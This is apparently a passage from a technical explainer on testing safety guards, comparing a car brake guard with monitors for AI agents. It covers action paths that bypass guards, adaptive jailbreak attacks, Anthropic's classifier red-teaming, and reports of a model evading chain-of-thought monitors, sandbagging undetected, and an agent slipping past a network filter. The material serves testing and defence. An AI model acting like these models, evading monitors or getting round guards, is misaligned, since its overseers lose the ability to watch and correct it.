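The guard must handle actions one at a time, or payments can exceed the spending limit. Suppose two payments of 300 euros to the same recipient arrive together, and the guard checks both before it adds either to the total. It allows both, and the recipient gets 600 euros. A guard with this flaw still passes the sweep of 33 million cases because the sweep never submits two payments at once.

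Testers also need to check what happens after a refusal. If a monitor records a forbidden attempt as a permanent violation, the guard may refuse everything the agent does afterwards. Resetting the monitor after every refusal may erase the record that the user withdrew access, and the guard may then allow actions it should refuse.

### guardscope: which actions the guard checks

Testers can measure whether every action passes through the guard. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's actions can take effect. An agent runs inside a harness, the program that passes the model's requests to tools. The harness calls tools over a network, but it may also write files itself, open network connections, start background processes or schedule jobs for later.

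Toyoda and colleagues then worked out what happens on each path under eight designs. The guard may check the action, something else, such as a block on network traffic, may prevent it, or the action may bypass both. On some paths, the outcome depends on how engineers connect the parts.

| Where the guard sits | Checked | Prevented | Depends | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
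| Gateway for network tool calls | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Gateway, with direct network traffic blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| The same, with local tool calls also sent through the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Harness's own permission checks | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Permission checks and a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Policy engine inside the harness | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Kernel of the operating system | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

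Five paths, including the harness's direct file operations and its background processes, bypass every design except the one in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so combining the other designs would not cover them. Most of the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified use designs with narrow coverage, although most of the classifications were based on documentation or source code.

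They also tested the designs on running systems. Every run replayed the same 15 actions without a language model, while a separate sensor in the kernel recorded what actually happened. They used the sensor's record as the reference and checked the guard's own log against it. Before each run, the test software submitted an action that the guard had to refuse. Otherwise, actions that got through while the guard was still starting up would have counted as bypasses.

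Permission checks and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which included file writes, new processes and access to passwords or keys. ActPlane, a guard in the kernel, checked seven of those eight and none of the tool calls. It missed a network message of a type it didn't monitor. Toyoda and colleagues ran each design separately, but on these figures the two designs together would check 14 of the 15 actions.

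ActPlane's result also shows that a guard's coverage depends on both where it runs and which operations its developers have connected to it. A guard in the kernel could in principle check at least 13 of the 15 paths, but a real product checks only the connected operations.

The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the figures for the others come from analysis alone. An action counts as "checked" if it passed through the guard, even if the guard made the wrong decision. A guard in the kernel has less information, since it may detect that a program opened a file but not which tool call caused this. The list of paths may grow. Kim and colleagues find that agents become open to more kinds of attack as developers give them more tools, memory and freedom to plan their own steps.

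Kekatos and colleagues found a similar gap in their simulated missions, partly because an agent happened to act in an unexpected order. Listing the paths systematically makes finding such gaps less dependent on luck.

### Which rules a guard can enforce

Some rules are impossible to enforce even for a guard that sees every action. Ray considers a guard that must decide on each action before it takes effect and can't undo it afterwards. To enforce a rule, the guard must prevent every violation without interfering with any sequence of actions that complies.

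Ray's main theorem shows that this is possible exactly when two conditions hold. First, every violation of the rule must become certain after a finite number of actions, so that nothing the agent does later can repair it. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property. Second, the guard must remember enough to determine which sequences of actions are still acceptable. The spending limit meets both conditions, since the violation occurs at the payment that takes a total above 500 euros and the guard needs to remember only the totals.

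By contrast, no such guard can enforce the rule "every payment must eventually get a confirmation". When the agent proposes a payment, the guard has no way to determine whether a confirmation will follow. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come. If it refuses, it may block a payment that would have been confirmed. A guard that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule, but the theorem covers only guards that must decide immediately. The designer could instead forbid new payments while an earlier one is unconfirmed, which the guard can enforce.

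The theorem assumes that the guard receives correct answers to any question of meaning, so it covers the ban on emailing personal data only if the judge never makes a mistake. It also assumes that a refused action has no effect.

Ray shows that the choice of rule language also determines what a program can check in advance. A designer might want to know whether a set of rules can ever trip, because a rule that never trips is probably a mistake. If the rules can use two counters that go up and down, with tests for zero, no program can answer this for every set of rules. A program can always answer it in a more limited language, where the counters only go up and the rules compare them with fixed numbers. In that language, all totals above the limit behave alike and one recipient can stand for the rest. The same simplifications made the spending limit small enough to sweep.

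### Benchmarks for guards that judge meaning

Testers evaluate a judge of a prompt's meaning by running it on labelled prompts and counting its mistakes. Ray had 23 judges score the same 132 short instructions, 97 of them ordinary tasks and 35 attackers' goals. When an attacker's goal was paired with an ordinary task, the judges scored the attacker's goal higher in 66% to 86% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

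Ray then calibrated each judge's threshold to limit missed detections. With a 5% limit, the method set every threshold so low that the judge would block everything. The small sample is enough to explain this, because a 5% limit requires at least 19 attackers' goals and each calibration used half of the instructions, which included only 17 or 18. With a 10% limit, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks.

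Small samples can also make a guard look better than it is. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) caught all 60 attacks of one kind and all 100 of another, but by the rule of three, it could still miss up to 5% of the first kind and 3% of the second. To catch every attack of a third kind, its threshold had to be lowered from 0.25 to 0.03. At that threshold, it raised no false alarms on 2,000 harmless prompts, but its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.15%.

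Test results also depend on the choice of harmless prompts. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) tests guards on harmless prompts that contain words common in harmful ones. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program would be an example. A sample of everyday requests contains few such prompts, so it may not show how often a guard reacts to a word instead of its meaning. A guard's benchmark score can also include refusals that the model would have made without the guard, which is the subject of *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026).

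No benchmark of single prompts can show what an agent does after a refusal. Ray therefore ran an agent through 949 test episodes with no guard and with each of two guards:

| Guard's judge | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 (4.7%) | – | 25.4% |
| 3-billion-parameter model | 4 (0.4%) | 78% | 18.0% |
| 7-billion-parameter model | 30 (3.2%) | 12% | 24.3% |

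The smaller model stopped most attacks, largely by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. The larger model's effect on attacks could be due to chance.

In a separate comparison of 389 matched runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the smaller model's guard, but five succeeded only with it. Ray takes these five as evidence that blocking changes what the agent does next. If the agent's behaviour varies from run to run, chance could also explain some of them.

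### Attackers who adapt

A failure rate is an average over a set of prompts, but an attacker needs only one prompt that works. Suppose the brake guard had a fault at one of its 4,194,304 input pairs. The failure rate would be about one in four million, and a test with random pairs would almost certainly miss the fault. But someone who knew the pair and could control the inputs could make the guard fail every time.

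If a text filter misses one in 10,000 harmful prompts from last year's logs, that rate predicts next year's failures only if next year's prompts come from the same source. An attacker breaks this assumption by seeing which prompts the filter refuses and choosing the next one accordingly. The attacker's chance of eventual success may therefore be close to 100%, and no number of sampled prompts can rule this out. Once an attempt succeeds, others can copy it.

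Ray expresses part of this problem as a formula. Suppose calibration limits the chance of an unsafe action during a task to δ. The task has H actions, and by altering the text that the judge reads, an attacker can raise the miss rate by at most η for each action. The chance of an unsafe task is then at most

δ + H·η

In Ray's test, one fixed addition to the text raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. With a limit of 2%, ten actions and an increase of 20 points, the formula gives 202%, which rules nothing out because it is above 100%. A designer can calibrate more strictly to leave room for η, but only if someone has proved how large η can be. Testing attacks shows only that η is at least as large as the worst effect found so far.

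*The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2026 USENIX Security study cited in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, reports in its title that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a way of writing prompts, that gets a model to produce answers its safeguards should block. Guards that enforce exact policies may hold up better, but there is little evidence either way. Toyoda and colleagues found only one published adaptive test of such a guard. The guard withstood the attack, but the test used a single template.

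### Red-teaming Anthropic's classifiers

In red-teaming, people try to defeat a guard and change their approach as they learn. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published two large studies of this kind. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to act as guards, using a written "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden content. One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the model's answer as the model generates it and can stop the answer partway.

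Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a field. To succeed, a participant had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None succeeded, though some obtained harmful information. When the answers had to be about as detailed as the unguarded model's, nobody got more than six of the ten.

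One report seemed to succeed at first, but the classifier had tripped correctly. A mistake in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens afterwards. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this fault, which resembles a brake guard that decides correctly but brakes too late.

The study's human testers spent thousands of hours attacking a prototype guard that refused far too many harmless requests. Their attacks are therefore evidence about a stricter guard than the later version, which had an acceptable refusal rate. The later version raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. In automated tests, the guarded model refused over 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone.

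#### The successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could exploit a guard in which one classifier read only the request and another read only the answer. The researchers replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads both together. To reduce computation, they put a smaller classifier in front, which passes on only suspicious conversations. In the final system, this first stage is a probe, a very simple classifier that uses numbers the guarded model has already computed, so it needs almost no extra computation.

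The red-teamers now had eight questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the normal detail.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
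| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. The one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no attack got the system to answer all eight questions with at least half the normal detail.

Cunningham and colleagues call this their strongest result, but one vulnerability is too few to rank the systems. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in about a million attempts, which is better evidence of an improvement. That comparison is still rough, because the systems guarded different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed during the programme.

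The improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the first study's 0.38%, but their own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073%. The final system refuses slightly more traffic than the two-stage system did. Its main advantage is that it needs less than a twentieth of the earlier design's computation.

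Participants in the bounty programme made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system. Experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. When a red team finds no jailbreak, the result therefore shows how much work that group did without success. It doesn't rule out success by people with more skill, more time or better tools.

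A language model graded the answers against a list of expected details, so the count of vulnerabilities also depends on that list and on the grader. An attack that produced half the detail on five questions would not count as high-risk, although the answers might still help someone.

### Why most alarms can be false

The two studies put a great deal of effort into keeping false refusals rare. Nearly all requests to a public chatbot are harmless, so most alarms can be false, as with the detector of unfamiliar images in the previous section. Suppose a guard catches 99% of harmful requests and gives a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful:

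| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Guard trips | 99 | about 5,000 |
| Guard does not trip | 1 | about 994,900 |

Only about 2% of the guard's alarms are correct. On a benchmark with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, it would raise 990 correct alarms and 5 false ones, so more than 99% would be correct.

Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The guard makes the right decision on 99.5% of the million requests, but a guard that never tripped would be right on 99.99%.

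How much the false alarms matter depends on the fallback. If the guard refuses, about 5,000 people with harmless requests get no answer. If it sends each alarm to a person for a two-minute review, the reviews take 170 hours and uncover 99 harmful requests. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.05% would leave about 500 false alarms, and one alarm in six would be correct.

A second stage makes a high false alarm rate in the first stage tolerable. In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues tested Anthropic's two-stage system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first stage, a probe, passed on about 5.5% of requests, but the final system flagged only about 0.05%. The flag rate doesn't measure how many of the flagged requests were harmful or how many harmful requests the system missed, because nobody had labelled the traffic.

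### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

Some monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. This can reveal a plan that the monitor could not detect from the actions alone. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* cites a 2025 paper in which researchers, several of them from OpenAI, called such monitoring valuable but "fragile". The monitoring works only as long as the written reasoning contains the relevant information.

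OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model's system card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, defines monitorability as how much incriminating information the reasoning contains about the model's misbehaviour. The card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

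OpenAI found that Astra had more control over what appeared in its reasoning. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid messages in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI stresses that the findings come largely from tests in which the model was instructed to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do more than what it tends to do.

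A reasoning monitor can get worse without any change to its own code. Terrosi and colleagues found the same in simulated cars, where retraining the controller reduced the monitor's coverage. A test of a reasoning monitor on Sol is therefore weak evidence of how well the same monitor works on Astra.

OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. But if the monitor that raises these flags relies partly on the model's written reasoning, the number could fall either because the model misbehaves less or because its reasoning reveals less. To find out which, testers need an oracle that doesn't depend on the reasoning, such as a record of what the model did to files and networks.

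Several safety experts quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) were less worried about Astra itself than that competitors might take the architecture further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability. OpenAI says it wants to preserve the ability to monitor a model through its chain of thought, but concludes that it also needs auditing methods that don't rely on it.

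## Evidence from flight tests and systems in use

Sweeps, simulations and bench tests check a brake guard only in situations that a tester thought of. Use in ordinary cars exposes it to whatever happens on the road, as often as it happens. Testers may not have thought of a mattress falling off a van, or of a driver who pulls up close behind the same parked lorry every morning before overtaking it, tripping the guard each time.

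Drivers may also switch the guard off because of its false alarms, and nobody can measure on a test bench how many will. Suppose the guard averts 90% of crashes while it is on, but 30% of drivers switch it off. If those drivers are as likely to crash as the others, the guard averts only 63% of crashes across the fleet.

### Recording decisions without acting on them

Engineers can collect some of this evidence before they let the guard intervene. In shadow operation, the monitor runs on the real system and records when it would trip, but it has no connection to the controls.

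Suppose the brake guard runs this way for a million kilometres and records 200 trips. In 190 of them, the driver carried on and passed the obstacle safely, which gives a rate of about one false alarm every 5,300 km on real roads, measured without braking any car needlessly. In the other ten, the driver braked hard just after the trip. These are harder to classify because the driver dealt with the danger, so nobody can tell whether the guard was needed.

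Like any test on recorded drives, shadow operation can't show the effects of an intervention, because the system never actually intervenes. For example, it can't show whether the car behind would have hit the braking car, or whether the driver would have resisted the braking.

### NASA's risk monitor for small drones

*Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management* (Ancel, Young and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor for an eight-rotor drone with a commercial autopilot. About once a second, the monitor uses data from the batteries, motors, satellite navigation and radio links to estimate the probabilities of five events, such as losing control. It also estimates the chance that a crash would injure someone on the ground. Other components track the distance to buildings and to the edge of the permitted area.

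A selector then chooses the most urgent response: land at once, return to the launch site, hold position or carry on. Before the selector sends a command, a small monitor derived from Copilot code checks that the autopilot can carry it out.

The team inserted faults into the logs of earlier flights and replayed the edited logs to the software. They chose 92 cases to represent every possible outcome of the probability model. The first run exposed a design error, and all 92 cases passed after the team fixed it.

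On 16 March 2022, the drone flew a triangular route of about 1.6 km past real and virtual buildings. The team had adjusted the monitor's thresholds so that it would trip, but the monitor sent no commands to the autopilot. At the first of seven labelled points, it recommended returning to the launch site because of simulated high winds. At the second, it recommended carrying on because a building would have sheltered people from a crash. At the third, it recommended holding position near a building. From the fourth point onwards, it recommended landing because the estimated battery life had fallen below two minutes.

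If the monitor had controlled the autopilot, it would have turned the drone back at the first point, so the drone would not have reached the other six. Ancel and colleagues planned later flights with live commands and expected to reset the system after each simulated failure. The shadow flight also can't show whether landing was wise. The monitor recommended landing when the drone was over the most crowded part of the simulated city, based on a battery estimate that still needed calibration.

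The flight showed that the parts exchanged data in the air and that the selector combined conflicting recommendations as designed. Because the team had set the thresholds to make the monitor trip, the flight can't be used to estimate how often it would raise false alarms.

### How Auto GCAS decides

Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-collision guard, has gone from test flights to more than a decade of use. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5g, and compares that path with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer, rather than enforcing a fixed minimum altitude. If the path would enter the buffer, Auto GCAS flies the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the ground. Engineers could verify this single manoeuvre in advance, and pilots already knew it from their training.

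According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers of the collision avoidance system ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". Putting collision prevention last proved critical in getting pilots to accept the system.

Auto GCAS stays inactive during aerial refuelling, at very low speeds and when a system it relies on has failed, because it could do harm in those conditions. With a faulty navigation unit, for example, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. It also stays inactive during landings so that it doesn't interfere with them. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, choose smaller buffers for low flying or switch the system off. All of these exceptions and options reduce the monitor's coverage.

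The designers also needed to define a nuisance activation. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and began to recover when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety and the timing of the recovery. The engineers measured timing as the seconds left before even an immediate recovery would scrape the ground. They concluded that an activation with less than 1.5 seconds left was not a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

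At 400 knots, an F-16 covers about 310 m in 1.5 seconds. A car at 20 m/s covers the brake guard's 2 m margin in only 0.1 seconds. Few drivers would therefore complain that the guard brakes too early, but the margin leaves very little room for error.

### Testing Auto GCAS before it entered service

Test pilots deliberately flew toward the ground to test an automatic collision avoidance system. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* reports more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in over 141 flight hours. Unlike shadow operation, these flights showed what happened after the guard took control of the aircraft.

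The flight tests also checked for unnecessary recoveries. On the last flight, the pilot flew so low that an engineer on board could see dirt rising from the desert floor, and the engineer reported no unnecessary recoveries. He had worked on the design since 1989, so he was not a neutral witness, but a recovery involves a 5g pull-up, which is hard to miss.

Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes later changes, made since 2010, to the predicted paths, recoveries and altitude buffers, partly to reduce nuisance activations. A later recovery system for the US Navy's older Hornet fighters went through similar tests. Seapower's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* reports 32 flights to test the system's responses to dives and another 16, over flat desert and mountains, to check for false warnings and recoveries.

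### What the saves can establish

The hazard is much rarer in service than in tests. When Auto GCAS was moving from the laboratory to procurement, Air Force Materiel Command reported that flying into the ground had destroyed 87 F-16s and killed 69 people since 1979, a rate of roughly three aircraft a year. The Air Force hoped to reduce these accidents by 98%.

The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to its F-16s in September 2014. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the system saved two pilots within four months, but two others died in the last two months of that year when their F-16s hit the ground or the sea. One of them had become disoriented on a landing approach. Since the system must not activate during landings, it might not have saved him even if his aircraft had carried it.

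Auto GCAS made its best-known save over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Cockpit warnings and his instructor's shouts over the radio had no effect. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. An earlier count, in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, gives 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. Both organisations helped develop the system. Counting a save also requires a judgement that the aircraft would have crashed without it. There is little doubt about this when the pilot is unconscious. In other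 cases, the system's late activation supports the judgement, because it leaves the pilot almost no time to recover unaided.

Twelve saves are strong evidence that Auto GCAS can work in real emergencies, but they don't establish how often it fails, because a count of saves leaves out the emergencies it missed. Even if it missed none, 12 saves would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 22%, at 95% confidence. Confirming a miss rate of no more than 2% at the same confidence would take 149 emergencies without a miss, or more than 80 years at the rate of the first ten saves.

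### The Uber crash: a guard that was switched off

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 driven by Uber's experimental software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The standard XC90 had collision warning and automatic emergency braking, Uber's software could also brake, and an operator sat behind the wheel. None of them braked hard before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated why.

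Volvo's warning and emergency braking switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving, because both companies considered the two systems incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no way to prioritize one of two conflicting commands.

Uber's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded its record of her movement each time the classification changed. It did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

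The software then held back the brakes for one second. Uber called this "action suppression" and had added it because of concerns that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when it began. After the pause, the software could no longer prevent the crash within its braking limit of 7 m/s², and it was designed not to brake hard just to soften an impact. With 0.2 seconds left before impact, it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

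The operator was the only remaining fallback. She had been looking down while a video played on her phone, and looked up about a second before the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Removing the one-second pause alone would have helped only a little. The software also let braking increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so the braking needed 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, and only 1.2 seconds were left before impact. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures gives an impact speed of 30 to 35 mph if the software had started to brake as soon as it recognised the emergency. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on braking increase fourfold. With both changes, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

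Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path to estimate what its own system would have done. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's braking was meant to respond to pedestrians. But the British test centre Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a track with a moving dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided it or slowed significantly before hitting it. Volvo's guard would therefore probably have prevented the death or made the collision much less severe.

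All this evidence is about a car with the guard switched on. Even if the sensors, rule, code and brakes of Volvo's guard had all passed their tests, the guard would not have protected the modified car in autonomous mode. A tester could have discovered this by letting Uber's software drive the finished car towards a dummy on a track. Such a test has to cover every operating mode, because Volvo's guard worked normally whenever a person drove the car.

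The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without replacing its full capabilities. Before it resumed tests on public roads in December 2018, Uber resolved both technical obstacles to keeping Volvo's guard on by changing its radar frequencies and working with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command takes priority.

Uber also abolished action suppression, its fixed pause before braking, and reported no increase in false alarms. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is little evidence about false alarms at the 45 mph it had allowed before. The designers of Auto GCAS also worried about false alarms, but they made the guard wait only while a recovery was still possible. Uber's pause could use up the time in which braking would have helped.

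### Why a clean record can mislead

Before the crash, Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Across all of Uber's test sites, the cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of these, and none involved a test car hitting a pedestrian.

This record is reassuring only if pedestrians often tested the software. By the rule of three, 50,000 trips without hitting a pedestrian put the rate of such collisions below 6 per 100,000 trips. But if someone crossed in front of the car away from a crosswalk on only 20 of those trips, the software's failure rate in such encounters could still be as high as 14%. If the operator braked in some of those cases, the software had even fewer successes. Uber's operators had occasionally met such pedestrians, and their training covered these encounters.

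Failures can also go uncounted because nobody notices them. An F-16 that hits a mountain leaves a wreck to investigate, but when a text filter lets a harmful request through, its log records the request as ordinary. In September 2026, OpenAI paused work after an agent in training got past a network filter. A known incident proves that a failure can happen, but working out how often it happens also requires knowing how many others went unnoticed.

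Two separate ways of finding failures can give a rough estimate of how many both missed. Suppose users report 20 harmful requests that a filter allowed in one month. An independent audit finds 15, including 6 that users also reported. The users therefore found 6 of the audit's 15 cases, or 40%. If they found the same share of all failures, the total is 20/0.4 = 50. The two methods together found 29 of them, so about 21 remain unknown. If both methods tend to find the same obvious cases, the 40% is too high and the true total is more than 50.

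## Combining the evidence and repeating it after a change

A brake guard can pass a full sweep and still fail to stop the car on a wet road. To decide whether a guarded car is safe, engineers have to combine the results of all the tests and look for gaps between them. They do this in an assurance case, a document that states a claim, the evidence for it and the reasoning that connects the two. An assurance case about safety is usually called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular context.

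Engineers often draw the argument as a chart in goal structuring notation. In *Safety Cases* (2024), which applies the method to advanced AI, rectangles represent claims and parallelograms represent the strategies that justify them. A table is enough for the brake guard.

### A short case for the brake guard

The main claim is that on dry roads, at up to 46 m/s, the guard stops the car before it hits a stationary obstacle, whatever the driving network does. The guard uses the corrected rule, which allows for the network to accelerate the car at up to 3 m/s² until the brakes take effect. Its threshold at 20 m/s is 44.5 m.

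| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Test of the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule is right | Proof that a car braking from the threshold stops in time | The car can brake at 6 m/s² and can't accelerate faster than 3 m/s² | Braking and acceleration runs on a track |
| The code implements the rule | Sweep of all 4,194,304 input pairs on the car's own processor | The comparator has no memory, and the oracle uses the right units | Code review, a sweep in shuffled order, an oracle written by someone else |
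| The guard acts in time | Bench and track measurements of no more than 0.3 s | No delay in use is longer than the longest one measured | Bench runs with the processor fully loaded, then delay logs from real cars |
| The fallback makes the car safe | Track runs in which the car brakes to a halt | The brakes work, and the traffic behind can stop | Brake check at every start, simulated traffic, records of rear-end collisions |

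The whole table depends on two further assumptions, that the distance reading is accurate to within the margin and that the network cannot overwrite the guard's memory. Each needs its own evidence, such as radar tests with motorcycles for the first and attempts to corrupt the memory from the network's side for the second.

Not all the tests in the last column are conclusive. A code review can establish that the comparator has no memory, but logging can't prove that a delay longer than those logged will never occur. The assessor has to decide whether the remaining doubt is acceptable.

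*Safety Cases* describes the option of giving each claim a probability and combining the probabilities into an overall estimate of risk. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of the four claims. If the claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 80% to 95%. To be 95% confident in the whole case without knowing how the claims are related, the assessor would need 98.75% confidence in each claim.

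### How a failure comes back as a test

Suppose a guarded car is travelling down a 7% slope at 20 m/s when the guard trips. The car stops 0.8 m from a barrier, but the rule should have left at least 2 m. According to the log, the car braked at 5.3 m/s² instead of the 6 m/s² the engineers had measured on a level track, because gravity was pulling it down the slope.

They first recreate the event in the simulator. If the simulated car doesn't also stop about 0.8 m from the barrier, they have to correct the simulator before relying on it. Then they vary the conditions. In the real event, the network kept the car's speed constant until the brakes took effect. In a simulated version where the network accelerates the car at 3 m/s² during that time, the car hits the barrier at about 5.5 m/s.

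The engineers then put 5.3 m/s² into the rule, which raises the threshold at 20 m/s to 49.3 m. They update the oracle and repeat the sweep on the car's processor, which takes less than a minute. A plot of the new decisions shows that at speeds above 43.9 m/s, the threshold now exceeds the largest distance the guard can represent, so the guard would brake on an empty road. The main claim covers speeds up to 46 m/s, so the engineers have to lower that limit. They also have to limit the claim to slopes of 7% or less, because the car would brake even more weakly on steeper ones.

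Finally, they test the new version on the bench and the track. They count the false alarms again, since the guard now brakes almost 5 m earlier, and they keep the slope in the simulator's permanent set of scenarios. If the engineers found a delay of 0.5 s on the bench, they would follow the same steps, unless they could fix the hardware instead.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar process for a language model that works on long tasks by itself. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions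 than before, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be of low severity.

The replay shows that the safeguards would have helped with those incidents, but it is weaker evidence about new ones because the developers knew about those incidents when they designed the safeguards. OpenAI reports that improving the results on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use, although this is the company's own account. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* mentions an OpenAI publication from October 2026 that describes tests of its monitors on both simulated and recorded incidents. Some of the tests involved agents that tried to evade or disable the monitors.

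### When two tests miss the same faults

Multiplying the miss rates of two layers of testing underestimates how many faults remain if both layers tend to miss the same ones. Suppose simulation and hardware tests each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1%, so 10 out of 1,000 faults get through. But if the hardware tests miss half of the faults that simulation misses, 50 get through, or 5%, which is five times as many. The hardware tests are still worth running, because they halve the number of faults left after simulation.

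Tests miss the same faults when they have something in common:

- **The same scenarios.** Bench time is scarce, so engineers often pick the bench scenarios from the simulator's library. If the library has no slopes, neither test will include one.
- **The same oracle.** If the sweep and the proof both use one person's formula, they will both confirm any mistake in it.
- **The same mistaken requirement.** If the requirement mentions only stationary obstacles, the guard can pass every test and still hit a car that is reversing out of a driveway.

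A mistaken requirement is the most serious of these because it can affect every layer. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note that complex systems often fail even though every component meets its requirements. The components may interact unexpectedly, or the requirements may be wrong. Their examples include the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket and the Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, an automatic flight-control function.

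If the 5% of faults that both tests miss all come from one mistaken requirement, ten more tests based on that requirement will miss them too. Having someone who didn't write the requirement look for hazards it leaves out, or running the guard in shadow operation on real roads, would help more.

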